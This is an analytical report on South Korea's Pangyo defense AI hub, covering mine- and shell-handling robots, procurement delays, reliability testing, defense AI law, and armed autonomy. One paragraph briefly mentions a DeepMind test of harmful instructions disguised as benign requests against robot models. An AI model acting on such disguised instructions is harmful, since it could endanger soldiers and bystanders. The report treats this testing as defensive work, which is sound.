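Mud can affect both a robot's feet and its cameras. A foot that sinks takes more force to pull out, and the robot may tip over if it moves as it would on solid ground. Developers can add soft ground to the simulation, as the KAIST team did with sand, but unlike sand, mud sticks. Mud on a camera lens is a simpler problem, though it could still end a mission. Developers can add random patches of dirt to training images and mount a second camera elsewhere on the body.

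Smoke hides the shell from ordinary cameras and scatters the light of laser scanners. Thermal cameras work through some kinds of smoke, but military smoke can block them too. Radar penetrates smoke better, but its images are too coarse to guide a gripper. In thick smoke, the robot should probably stop before gripping the shell. It will do this only if it detects that its view has become unreliable, so the training data must include degraded images paired with the right response.

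When jamming cuts off the operator, the robot needs to run its models on board. This is possible at this size because 3 billion parameters take up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes each. It is harder to decide what the robot should do if the link fails while it is holding the shell. Returning to the operator is a sensible default when the gripper is empty, but here it would bring the shell to the soldiers, and dropping the shell is no better. The robot might hold still for a set time and then slowly lower the shell where it stands. Bomb disposal teams sometimes jam radio signals to stop a remote-controlled bomb from going off, so many of their robots can trail a cable, though it may catch on a wooded slope.

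An enemy could also try to misuse the instructions. Google DeepMind published a test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 percent of them, up from 82 percent for an older robotics model. An army robot would also need to check who is sending an instruction, even if it sounds harmless.

Rare objects are the hardest of these problems for a system that learns from examples. *MineInsight* (Malizia et al., 2025) is one of the few open collections of images for mine detection by robots. It covers 15 types of landmine and 20 ordinary objects that a robot might confuse with them, with about an hour of recordings made by day and night. That is far less than the 20,000 hours used to train a general robot model, though the models used in Korea will differ.

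A team could scan inert munitions in three dimensions and place them in thousands of scenes on the virtual battlefield, with different amounts of rust, soil and grass. The training would be limited by the list of munitions, which wouldn't include homemade bombs, so the robot needs a way to report that it doesn't recognize an object. A model trained to choose among 50 shells will classify even a gas bottle as one of them, often with high confidence. Developers can set a confidence threshold below which the robot refers the object to the technician, and test it with objects kept out of the training data.

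### From the simulator to the firing range

Before the example robot is tested on a slope, the team would simulate the complete job many times and fix the most common failures. The team would then run trials with an inert shell, first indoors at Pangyo, which has the space, and then at an Army training ground. At the training ground, the team would check whether the shell reached the sand. A sensor inside the shell could also record every knock, and a camera could show how close the robot's feet came to it. The team would treat one fall onto the shell as worse than ten attempts in which the robot gave up and waited.

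The risk of failure grows with each step of a job. If walking, recognizing, gripping, lifting, carrying and putting down each work 96 percent of the time, independently, the whole job works only 78 percent of the time. An operator who can take over during gripping would prevent some of these failures, which is one reason the first useful version will probably have a person at the controls for part of the job.

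The trial should also include conditions that the team left out of training, such as wet leaves or a shell of another caliber, to test whether the robot has learned something general. If the success rate collapses, the engineers add recordings of the failed attempts to the training data and use them to find which part of the simulation to correct. The Army's testing and purchasing procedures would determine how many attempts are enough before anyone tries a live shell.

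## From an Army request to equipment in use

South Korea's traditional way of buying major military equipment keeps the people who develop it apart from the people who use it. One of the services states a need, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether it becomes a formal requirement. DAPA then plans the project and applies for money, and a company or ADD develops the system, often over many years. The military tests the finished product, and DAPA orders it in quantity only after the military declares it fit for combat use.

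Each step protects the state from paying for something that nobody needs or that doesn't work. But soldiers describe what they want at the beginning and don't see the result until near the end. By then, 김 reports, the technology may be hard for the military to use or already out of date. This delay is a bigger problem for AI than for trucks. An army that wrote its requirements in 2016 could not have asked for today's vision-language-action models, because Google's researchers didn't publish the transformer, the design behind them, until 2017.

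### The route through the hub

At Pangyo, soldiers work with the developers from the request to the proof of concept. If an engineer unit wants a robot to search a path for plastic mines, for example, the center brings together companies and researchers who know about radar, walking robots and image recognition. If the results convince the Army that units need the robot, it passes the project to a follow-up program such as rapid development.

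A sergeant on the team could point out in the first week that the robot has to fit in the unit's truck, or that nobody can use a small touchscreen in winter gloves. Under the old procedure, a problem like that might appear only in the final tests, when changes are expensive. Soldiers can also mislead a team, for instance if they all come from one unit that works in unusual terrain.

The hub does not buy equipment for the Army, so everything after the proof of concept depends on others. It is unclear which office decides whether a project continues, how well a robot has to perform, and which budget pays for the next stage. The Army may soon have an obvious office to decide whether projects continue. According to *국방으로 넓어지는 로봇 시장…주파수·실증·표준화 등 과제* (김, 2026), it planned to create a future strategy staff department in December 2026 with a section for robots and physical AI.

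DAPA has had its own fast procurement routes since 2020. Through one, Hyundai Rotem delivered two uncrewed ground vehicles to the Army in 2021 for a trial of about six months. DAPA signed the first production contract for such vehicles only in 2026, with a competitor of Hyundai Rotem.

The center should be able to form teams faster with AX 100+, its council of companies, because it can turn to firms it already knows instead of starting a search. The name suggests a goal of more than 100 members, but 김 doesn't give the current number or name the five divisions.

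Membership does not guarantee a sale. If DAPA later invites open bids, a rival can win the order with an idea that the Pangyo team developed, so companies will be less willing to put their own money into a proof of concept. If DAPA buys directly from the team, it saves time but gives up competition on price, and companies outside the council may complain that the team helped write the requirement. The hub's procedure, as Noh described it, does not settle which method DAPA will use.

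### AX-Sprint

AX-Sprint is a separate program for AI products that are close to the market. Eleven ministries announced it in March 2026. Asiae's *Government Invests 754 Billion Won in AI Commercialization... 'AX-Sprint' Fully Launched* reports that the government will spend 754 billion won over two years, including 140 billion won in loans, on 246 products. Of these, 145 should be on sale within one year and 101 within two. The money is for processors, prototypes, production lines and certification, not research. Digital Today adds that companies could apply alone or in a consortium with customers, universities and research institutes.

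The defense ministry's share is 20 projects with 40 billion won in government money by 2027 (Kim, 2026, *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation*). That averages 2 billion won per project, at least 13 times what the Busan hub offered companies per project in 2026, although the Busan money covered only a few months. The ministry wants to take AI proven in civilian use, test it in military units and then introduce it across the armed forces.

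In the best-known project, a group led by Samsung SDS is developing a military smartphone that can control drones from several manufacturers. Other projects turn drone video into 3D maps, forecast the weather for operations, or predict when equipment will break down. None of the projects Kim lists is a ground robot for mines or explosives.

Unlike the hub, AX-Sprint is linked to public purchasing. The state procurement agency can designate a good product as "innovative", and public bodies may then buy it through a negotiated contract or a pilot purchase. A Pangyo robot could use the same route after its proof of concept. But the ministry has already chosen its 20 projects, and the announced funding runs only to 2027, so the robot would need a new round.

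### What the 18 to 24 months cover

Noh wants to cut a process that took 10 to 15 years to between 18 months and two years. He said the old figure ran "from requirement to development", which seems to mean from when the military states a need to when the developer has a finished system. Production, delivery and the training of ordinary units come later.

It is less clear what the new figure of 18 to 24 months covers. Noh presented it as a shorter version of the same process, but the hub's own work ends with a proof of concept, which is much less than a finished system. The comparison is misleading if the new period also ends there. If it includes rapid development, the target is demanding but possible on paper. For example, a team could spend six months on the proof of concept, wait three months for the Army's decision and develop the system for another year. Either way, a robot that meets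 the target could still be a year or more from regular use.

The two figures may also describe different kinds of equipment. A new missile needs an engine, a launcher and a production line, and few of the parts are sold ready-made. A hub that adapts a commercial four-legged robot would finish sooner even under the old rules.

The state budget alone could take up most of the time. Ministries normally submit their requests by the end of May for the year that begins the following January. A team that completes a proof of concept in June 2027 would just miss the deadline for 2028, and on the ordinary schedule it would wait a year and a half, until January 2029, for new money. The ministry could avoid the wait with a fund that is not tied to named projects. At a defense AI seminar in August 2026, participants called for changes to both budgeting and the way the military states its needs, according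 to 이 (2026), in *[현장] 국방 AI도 '풀스택'…"예산·소요제기 체계 바꿔야*.

The only evidence of speed so far is Noh's claim of nearing a proof of concept in about three months. The center does not appear to have published any results. Noh spoke on 3 December, so the talks with the Army must have begun by early September, more than a month before the hub opened. His claim may also apply to only some of the center's three assigned projects. Even if it holds for all three, it is little evidence of how long the slower stages that follow will take.

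### Ten years to a contract: the Arion-SMET

Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, an electric uncrewed ground vehicle, shows how long those stages can take. It follows a soldier or drives supplies to a preset destination, and it can carry a remote-controlled machine gun. If it loses radio contact completely, it retraces its route, according to 최 (2026), in *[현장] 병사 대신 먼저 달린다⋯우리 군 '무인전투차량' 아리온스멧 공개*.

| Date | Step | Time since the start |
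|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Development begins as a civil-military project | – |
| Late 2023 | The US Department of Defense tests the second generation | about 7 years |
| 16 July 2026 | DAPA selects the third generation | about 10 years |
| 4 September 2026 | Hanwha and DAPA sign the production contract | about 10 years |
| 2027–2028 | Army and Marine Corps infantry units receive the vehicles | 11 to 12 years |

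*Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield* (Bahk, 2026) gives the dates for development, the American trials and the contract. Building two generations of the vehicle and getting the second to the United States for testing took roughly seven of the ten years before the contract. Hanwha then used what it had learned from earlier trials to build a third generation.

Almost three more years passed between the American tests and the contract. The selection alone ran more than a year late, according to 이 (2026), in *1년 표류 끝···한화에어로 軍 무인차 사업자 선정*. Hanwha was competing with Hyundai Rotem's HR-Sherpa. On 1 July 2026, DAPA had finished the price talks but was still evaluating the two vehicles. 최 (2026), in *한화에어로 vs 현대로템...다목적무인차량 사업자 7월말 선정*, expected a decision at the end of the month. DAPA made its choice two weeks after 1 July and signed the contract 50 days later.

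If DAPA had chosen on time, the contract might have come in 2025, about nine years after the start. The Arion-SMET is an imperfect test of the hub's target because its timeline is measured from the start of development, not from an Army requirement. A Pangyo team that began with a commercial robot could skip much of the first seven years. But the second-generation vehicle existed in 2023, and the first deliveries of its successor are due in 2027. Those last stages take longer than the hub's entire target of 18 to 24 months, and the hub doesn't control them.

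A budget shortfall could also delay the deliveries. DAPA requested 8.8 billion won for the vehicles in 2027, but the draft budget contained only 350 million, about 4 percent of that, according to 김 (2026), in *수출 정조준"… K방산, 홀대에도 국내 무인전력 수주경쟁*. The whole project is worth 49.63 billion won. Hanwha said that it would prepare for production as planned, and the project continues under the contract. But 350 million won cannot pay for many vehicles, so unless parliament adds money or DAPA has some left from earlier years, most of them will probably arrive in 2028, which is also the fielding target in 이데일리's *한화에어로, 軍 다목적 무인차량 사업 따냈다…2028년 전력화 목표* (2026).

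The contract has already helped Hanwha abroad. Romania, Canada and Finland have asked for information about the vehicle. Song Bang-won, who heads a defense industry research group, was not surprised by their interest, because the South Korean military had declared the vehicle fit for combat use. A company could not get that endorsement from a proof of concept at Pangyo.

### What a proof of concept cannot show

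Several other South Korean uncrewed systems failed in testing. In 2026, neither of the two models offered as a rifle-firing drone met the performance requirements. DAPA stopped the purchase of a coastal reconnaissance drone after the drone failed its tests. A medium-sized attack drone still in development crashed four seconds after takeoff during a trial at sea in August. 김 links the low budgets for domestic systems to such weaknesses. The draft budget included about 95 percent of the money DAPA had requested for a foreign attack drone.

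Some of the time the old procedure takes is therefore well spent. A proof of concept shows that a robot can do a job at least once, usually with its developers standing by. It does not show whether a conscript can operate the robot after a week's training, whether the joints survive a winter outdoors, or whether a factory can build 100 identical ones at a reasonable price. Above all, it involves too few attempts to show how often the robot fails.

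Suppose the robot fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, the team needs enough attempts to push this chance down to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure rate under 1 percent, the team needs about 300 attempts without a failure. For under 0.1 percent, it needs about 3,000. A single failure raises the number considerably:

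| Failures seen | Attempts to show under 1% | Attempts to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

A demonstration with ten successes in a row rules out only failure rates above about 26 percent. A robot that drops one shell in 20 would complete such a demonstration without a mistake 60 percent of the time.

If one attempt at moving a practice shell takes 20 minutes, including the reset, 300 attempts take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The team could fit that into an 18-month project. The 3,000 attempts would take one robot about six months. Several identical robots could share the work, and simulation could find many faults beforehand, but simulated attempts cannot simply count toward the total because simulation differs from reality.

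The result also applies only to the conditions of the trial. Completing 300 attempts without a failure on a dry slope in May doesn't establish the failure rate on frozen ground in January. For the same assurance in four separate conditions, the Army would need 1,200 attempts and would have to wait for the right seasons, however fast the development.

The Army should set stricter limits on failures that could do more harm. If a supply robot gets stuck once in 100 trips, soldiers can go and fetch it, but a robot that drops a live shell once in 100 attempts could destroy itself and whatever is nearby. The team should therefore count harmless stops separately from dangerous errors, and use the long trials to test for the dangerous ones.

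Hanwha told reporters that its Arion-SMET had completed the military's selection tests without a single mechanical failure. Bahk does not give the number of runs or the distance, which are needed to judge the claim. By the same rule, 3,000 trouble-free kilometers would show with 95 percent confidence that the vehicle averages at least 1,000 kilometers between breakdowns, while 300 kilometers would support a minimum of only 100. A vehicle can also get lost or stop in front of tall grass without any mechanical failure.

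Even the reported top speed varies. 이 gave 43 kilometers per hour in July, 최 gave 50 on paved roads in August, and Bahk gave 60 in September. The load and the surface may explain the differences, but a buyer needs a figure measured under stated conditions.

### Frequencies, test sites, standards and small companies

Radio frequencies are among the main reasons the robot industry gives for machines being slow to reach the Army, according to 김's report on the defense robot market. A remote-controlled robot has to send video to its operator. If each one sends five megabits per second, 20 robots in the same area need 100 megabits per second on top of the unit's normal radio traffic. A company may get temporary permission to use one frequency band for a trial and later learn that the Army has to use another. It would then have to change the radio and repeat some of the tests. Robots that are more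 autonomous need less bandwidth, but an operator who has to approve a robot's grip on a shell still needs a clear picture.

Companies also lack places to test a robot repeatedly under military conditions. Such tests can require a muddy slope, inert munitions and permission to jam the robot's signals, and few start-ups have all of these. The Army is expanding the units that try out combinations of soldiers and robots, and it is building digital twins of its training grounds in which robots can learn. The digital twins would suit Pangyo well, because the hub could train a robot on a virtual version of the ground where soldiers will test it. But 300 attempts on the real ground would occupy it for weeks, and other units need it for training.

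Without common standards, it is hard for one operator to use robots from several companies. Drones already have this problem. Each model has needed its own control equipment, so the ministry is paying for a phone that works with several models. The robot industry wants a common architecture and common interfaces, so that a mine sensor from one company fits on another company's robot and reports to the same screen. But if the Army sets a detailed standard too early, it may tie itself to a design that is out of date in two years. It could start with connectors, power supply and message formats, which change more slowly than AI models.

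Common interfaces would help small companies most. Jang Hee-seong, a professor at Wonkwang University, advises them to turn their existing technology into modules rather than try to build complete defense products. A maker of factory robots could adapt its motors, gearboxes, sensors or controllers to military conditions and sell them to a large contractor. About 40 South Korean companies already supply parts for the Arion-SMET.

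This advice is realistic but only partly fits the hub's promise to start-ups. A company that supplies a gearbox depends on Hanwha or Hyundai Rotem for its orders and has little contact with soldiers, whereas at Pangyo it could work with soldiers directly. A start-up cannot currently take a trained model out of the secure zone, so the module may also be the main thing it can sell to other customers. The most likely outcome for a successful start-up at Pangyo is probably that it develops the idea with the Army and a large company builds the robot.

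### The case for speed

Most speakers at a defense AI conference at the National Assembly on 6 July 2026 thought that delay was the greater danger. Eugene Choi, who heads the Korean branch of Shield AI, an American maker of software for autonomous aircraft, gave the keynote. He argued that the side that integrates, checks and fields AI fastest will have the military advantage (류, 2026, *국방 AI 골든타임, 핵심은 '속도전'*). He thinks this will depend on machines that keep working when an enemy jams satellite navigation and cuts communications. He also wants one operator to command several of them.

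Shield AI sells such systems and would gain from faster purchasing, as would most of the other companies on the program. The argument is still serious, because an enemy who learns to jam a drone's control signal can make the drone useless within weeks, and a ten-year procedure is too slow to respond. Cho Kyu-tae, head of the AI lab at LIG D&A, added that South Korean developers will fall further behind the world's leaders if they wait too long to try things out.

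The argument is weaker for mine clearance because plastic mines already in the ground do not change, although North Korea could change the design of new ones. The Pangyo hub has better reasons to work quickly, because soldiers are still searching the DMZ on foot and robot models are improving so fast that a design fixed today may be outdated before it reaches a unit.

Park Ji-hwan, whose company ThinkforBL works on AI reliability, objected at the conference that developers cannot leave reliability for later. He wants them to narrow the difference between laboratory data and real battlefields from the start. Like the advocates of speed, he has a commercial interest in his advice. Cho partly agreed, saying that developers cannot check many features of an AI system until they run it, and that companies need public support for field trials because the trials are expensive.

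Frequent updates deepen the disagreement. Kim Min-sung of the AI company MakinaRocks told the conference that the military needs a platform on which it can retrain models and send them back to units whenever tactics change. But a retrained model may fail where the old one succeeded, so strictly speaking, the 300 clean attempts count only for the old version and the count starts again. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 attempts would take a single machine more than a month of nonstop running, so a team that updates its robot every month could never complete them.

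The Army could ease this by freezing the parts that can cause an accident, such as the limit on gripping force, and updating the rest more freely. It could also give early robots to a few units to practice on inert munitions, with an operator at the controls. Twenty robots each doing one exercise a day would complete 3,000 exercises in 150 days, on different ground and with the soldiers who will use them. Park Mae-hun, who leads Hanwha's research on teaming soldiers with uncrewed vehicles, has another reason to want such experiments. He told Bahk and other reporters that the military has little reason to buy new machines if it uses them in the same way as the old ones.

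## The rules that apply and the question of weapons

South Korea had no law specifically for military AI when the Pangyo hub opened. The country's general AI law exempts systems made only for defense, and a bill to fill the gap was still before the National Assembly in October 2026. Older rules on secrecy, purchasing and armed conflict apply to the hub's work, but lawmakers did not write them for robots that learn from examples.

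### The AI Basic Act and its defense exemption

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act and its enforcement decree, the government's detailed rules for carrying it out, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. An index of the Act from KLRI (2026), a state institute that translates Korean laws, lists 17 articles on promoting the AI industry and 10 on ethics and trust. The ethics and trust articles cover transparency, safety and the assessment of "high-impact" systems.

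Article 4 exempts defense AI from the whole Act if it serves only national defense or security and is of a kind that the decree specifies. A company therefore can't exempt its robot just by calling it military.

English accounts of the first condition differ. NYCU, a university in Taiwan, describes the exempt systems as "developed or used solely" for defense or security, while Chambers' *A new era for AI* has "developed and used exclusively". The Korean text joins the two verbs with a raised dot, which can mean either "and" or "or". The difference matters at Pangyo because companies there are supposed to bring in civilian technology, which may not have been developed solely for defense. The table assumes that the decree covers the system in question.

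| Example | "Developed or used solely" | "Developed and used exclusively" |
|---|---|---|
| Mine detector trained on Army data, used only by the Army | Exempt | Exempt |
| Commercial walking software in an Army robot | Exempt in the Army's robot | Covered, because the company developed it for civilian customers too |
| Mine detector developed for the Army, later sold to a charity | Exempt | Covered |

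In the last case, the "or" version would oddly keep a product exempt even after civilians started using it. The "and" version fits the Act's purpose better, but companies at Pangyo would be safer with an official ruling. The government revised the decree in July 2026, but MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes changes to public procurement and to support for start-ups and vulnerable groups, not to defense.

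Even without the exemption, the Act would require little of Pangyo. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists the fields in which AI can count as high-impact, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, hiring and loans. A self-driving supply vehicle might come under transport, but a mine-clearing robot fits none of the listed fields. The decree can add more fields.

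The Act's safety duty for very large models is even less relevant to the hub's work. It applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which would take Pangyo's eight processors about 440 years at their realistic combined speed of 7.2 petaflops.

### The proposed defense AI law

Thirty-three lawmakers submitted a bill for an Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence on 27 January 2026, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). They argued that the exemption in the AI Basic Act leaves the state without a legal basis for regulating the development, operation and safety of defense AI. Their bill would create a national strategy for defense AI and a framework for its safe and responsible use.

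Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026) puts more weight on the bill's other purpose, promoting AI in defense research. The lead sponsors are Yu Yong-weon of the opposition People Power Party, who brought up the number of North Korean mines at October's parliamentary audit, and Boo Seung-chan of the ruling Democratic Party. Support from both parties improves the bill's chances of passing.

On 2 September 2026, the ministry made a defense AI law part of its own plans (오, 2026, *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*). The plans center on "sovereign AI", meaning AI that South Korea builds and controls itself. On 7 October, the ministry told the National Assembly that it wanted the January bill enacted by the end of the year to make defense AI safe and reliable (이, 2026, *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정*).

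A defense law passed in December might not take effect for some time. The AI Basic Act took effect almost 13 months after it passed. With a similar delay, Pangyo's first projects would finish their proofs of concept, and perhaps some trials in Army units, before the defense law took effect.

It is unclear how much the bill requires on testing, human control and responsibility. A general duty to make AI safe would change little, because developers already say they do this. To make a difference at Pangyo, the law would have to specify who decides how many trials are enough, who may change a robot's software after those trials, and who investigates accidents.

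Suppose a robot drops a live shell and injures a soldier. The company blames the Army's training data, the Army blames the operator, and the operator followed the model's output. Article 29 of South Korea's constitution prevents soldiers injured on duty from suing the state for damages beyond the compensation set by statute. The soldier could try suing the manufacturer, but if the Army has kept the model on its own network and retrained it, the manufacturer can argue that the version that failed was no longer its product.

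The ministry does not appear to have published guidelines on military AI for the hubs. The closest substitute is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted and South Korea endorsed in 2023. Endorsing states commit to testing military AI throughout its life, training the people who use it, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments would suit a bomb disposal robot well, but they are not legally binding and set no minimum number of tests.

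### Skills that also serve armed robots

The tasks announced for Pangyo do not include attacks, but weapons could use many of the same capabilities. A robot that can carry a radar across a wooded slope can also carry a gun. A program that finds mine casings in grass would need new training images to find soldiers, but the training method would be much the same. The ability to work without satellite navigation or a radio link may be even more valuable in an armed robot, because an enemy has more reason to jam it.

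Some of the skills transfer to weapons better than others. A gun on a motorized mount does not need a hand that can lower a shell gently into sand. Moving over rough ground and recognizing objects matter most for weapons, and all four of Pangyo's tasks require at least the ability to move over rough ground.

Hanwha's Arion-SMET combines cargo and weapons in one vehicle. At a demonstration in September, Bahk saw its 7.62-millimeter machine gun stay on a target while the vehicle drove. The software can detect and track targets, but Hanwha's Park Mae-hun said that firing requires an operator's decision. He also said that a person must check an AI recommendation based on video before a target is treated as hostile. By this account the Arion-SMET is not an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. But the vehicle can already drive itself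 and track a target, so turning it into one would require few new parts and mostly involve changes to software and operating rules.

South Korea has had this argument before, over the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin (later Hanwha Aerospace) developed for the DMZ in the 2000s. Reports that the gun had an automatic firing mode drew foreign criticism, but the company maintained that a soldier had to approve each shot.

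Other companies are planning weapons with more autonomy. Kim (2026) reports in *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons* that Hyundai Rotem is developing a tank with AI-based fire control for the early to mid-2030s. Hanwha wants a future version of its K9 howitzer to operate without a crew. Hyundai Rotem belongs to Hyundai Motor Group, whose August agreement with the Army includes data analysis at the Pangyo hub. This connection raises the question of where the data may go, but neither the company nor the Army has linked the tank to Pangyo.

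Naver Cloud has been more direct, presenting plans at its September seminar to use world models and 3D terrain reconstructions in autonomous weapon systems, as 최 reports. One of its technical heads showed an internal simulation in which AI steered a drone, and said his team had built it within weeks of entering the defense business. The company was also testing the software on real aircraft, but it did not name the drone or say when the tests would finish.

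The ministry wants to reuse AI across different systems. 김 (2026), in *국방부, 독자 AI 기반 '전장 특화모델' 만든다*, describes its plan for common modules, including one that analyzes images of targets, which developers could build into future command systems. A separate program, the DAS project, is to place robots and uncrewed ground vehicles at military test sites from 2027 and use their data in a world model. The Yangjae hub's target recognition would fit into such a system. Pangyo's ban on taking models out of the secure zone limits what companies can do with them, but it doesn't necessarily stop the military from using a Pangyo model for another purpose.

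This argument goes too far, however, when used against the hub itself. A robot that carries parts in a car factory also has to move and recognize objects, and Hanwha developed an armed vehicle without help from Pangyo. Closing the hub would give up machines that might spare soldiers from searching for mines on foot, with little effect on the companies' weapons programs. The argument better supports setting written limits on later uses while the robots are still unarmed.

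### Approval before a robot gets a gun

A supporter of the hub can reply that a robot's basic skills don't determine its use, because officials decide later whether to buy an armed version and commanders decide when soldiers may use it. This reply is good if someone has to approve the change from an unarmed robot to an armed one and has clear grounds for refusing.

Officials can reject equipment at several stages of South Korea's procurement procedure, but they mainly consider whether the forces need it and whether it works. An armed robot could pass every stage even if its operator had only two seconds to check each target.

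South Korea joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1982. Article 36 of that treaty requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A robot that only carries water is not a weapon, so the duty would begin when someone plans to arm it. The treaty lets each state choose its own review procedure and doesn't require it to publish the results. It is unclear how South Korea would review an AI model that changes with every update.

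The ministry has also created an assistant minister's post to support AI and other advanced technology. A draft decree from early 2026 would give the assistant minister a seat on the Defense Acquisition Program Promotion Committee, which oversees major weapons purchases, replacing the head of the ministry's force policy bureau. An official who understands AI could ask better questions about an armed robot, but the assistant minister is also responsible for spreading AI through the military. The draft gives the assistant minister no special power to stop a purchase.

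The United States has a more explicit rule than South Korea, which does not appear to have published a comparable one. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, adopted in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The word "appropriate" leaves much room for interpretation, and the directive allows waivers, but developers at least know which projects need approval and from whom.

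Command rules could provide another safeguard. After the martial law crisis of December 2024, the ministry proposed changing the law on military service to give soldiers a legal basis for refusing unlawful orders, according to 이. Under that change, the operator of an armed robot could refuse an unlawful order to fire. If the robot selects its own targets, there may be no operator to refuse at the moment of attack, so the commander who activates it would have to judge beforehand whether the attack would be lawful.

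All these safeguards are weak against gradual change. The Army could buy a robot to carry supplies, add a camera for reconnaissance, install tracking software and finally mount a gun. Each step might look like a modest upgrade, and officials could approve the last one because the robot had already worked for years. A better rule would require a new review for any change that lets a robot carry a weapon, select a target or fire, even if the rest of the robot stays the same.

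Suppliers can impose limits too. In 2022, Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker that Hyundai Motor Group controls, and five other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. If Pangyo used robots from one of these companies, the supplier would have a reason to object to mounting a gun on them. The pledge would bind the Army only if the purchase contract included it.

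### The boycott of KAIST in 2018

In February 2018, eight years before the Pangyo hub opened, the university KAIST and the defense company Hanwha Systems opened a joint research center for defense and AI, which led to an international protest. The center's announced topics included command systems, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, aircraft training, and the recognition and tracking of objects. A weapon could use most of these technologies, though none was by itself an autonomous weapon.

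In April, more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST in an open letter organized by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales in Australia. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or work on projects with it until its president assured them that the center would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They did not demand that KAIST close the center or give up all military research.

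KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, responded within a day. He said that KAIST did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons and would not conduct research that violated human dignity, including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers called off the boycott a few days later, and the center continued.

The boycott worked quickly because KAIST could meet its demand without giving up much. The university did not have to drop any announced topic, and its statement did not provide for inspections or a published list of projects. "Meaningful human control" also had no agreed definition. Read loosely, the term could cover both an operator who studies targets before approving them and one who presses a button every two seconds.

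The pledge still applies to KAIST's work at the Daejeon hub. Shin made it for the whole university, so it covers work with new partners and in new buildings. He left office in 2021, but his departure did not cancel the pledge, and KAIST does not appear to have withdrawn it. Whether it would restrict the work depends on the project. An AI agent that schedules repairs would not conflict with it. If an agent chose targets and assigned drones to attack them without a person checking each decision, KAIST would have to explain how the pledge allowed that.

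The pledge has no effect on Ajou University, which wasn't part of the dispute. Ajou could make a similar commitment for Pangyo, ideally one that listed prohibited functions and specified who would check new projects against the list.

### South Korean civil society

South Korean civil society groups have criticized the legal gap around military AI, but none appears to have published a statement on the AX hubs. A report from APC (2025), an international digital rights network, and the Korean group Jinbonet lists the exemption for defense and security as one of the main controversies over the AI Basic Act. The two groups also object that the Act bans no uses of AI outright. Removing the exemption would therefore not by itself ban any weapons.

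The peace organization PEACEMOMO translated into Korean *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Procurement is a useful subject for South Korea because a purchase contract is one of the few places where the state could already require human approval or a record of every software change.

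The hubs may have escaped criticism so far because they are new and because Pangyo's public tasks would protect soldiers. Campaigners are more likely to oppose Yangjae because of its work on targets and battle plans.

### South Korea's position on autonomous weapons

South Korea supports international principles for military AI but has been wary of a treaty on autonomous weapons. At UN talks in Geneva in 2018, it joined a small group of states, including the United States, Russia, Israel and Australia, in opposing the start of treaty negotiations. By 2023 it had joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles based on existing international law. The articles would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and would have states limit factors such as target types and the duration and area of an operation.

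South Korea's votes in the UN General Assembly have been more favorable. In December 2023 it voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4 and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. It supported a follow-up resolution in 2024. These votes are compatible with its caution about a treaty because they support more discussion without committing it to a ban.

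In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Sixty-one countries endorsed its "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The document calls for legal reviews, appropriate human involvement and safeguards against malfunction, and says that people remain responsible for what military AI does. It covers all military AI, including systems for logistics and planning, so its principles also apply to Pangyo's unarmed robots.

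The Blueprint is not binding and leaves each government to decide how to carry it out. South Korea could carry it out through the defense AI law, for instance by requiring a legal review for armed robots and naming the official responsible for each system. Without such provisions, its domestic rules would remain vaguer than the principles it promoted at its own summit.

Governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). A UN expert group in Geneva had already been working on elements of a possible agreement, under a mandate that left the agreement's legal form open. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

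South Korea's exact stance on that decision is unclear. The positions it took before 2026 suggest that it would prefer rules based on existing law to a broad ban.

New international rules would probably have no direct effect on robots that find mines or carry supplies. If the Army later wanted to arm one of them, the rules could affect how much control an operator must keep, provided South Korea accepted them and added them to its own procedures.
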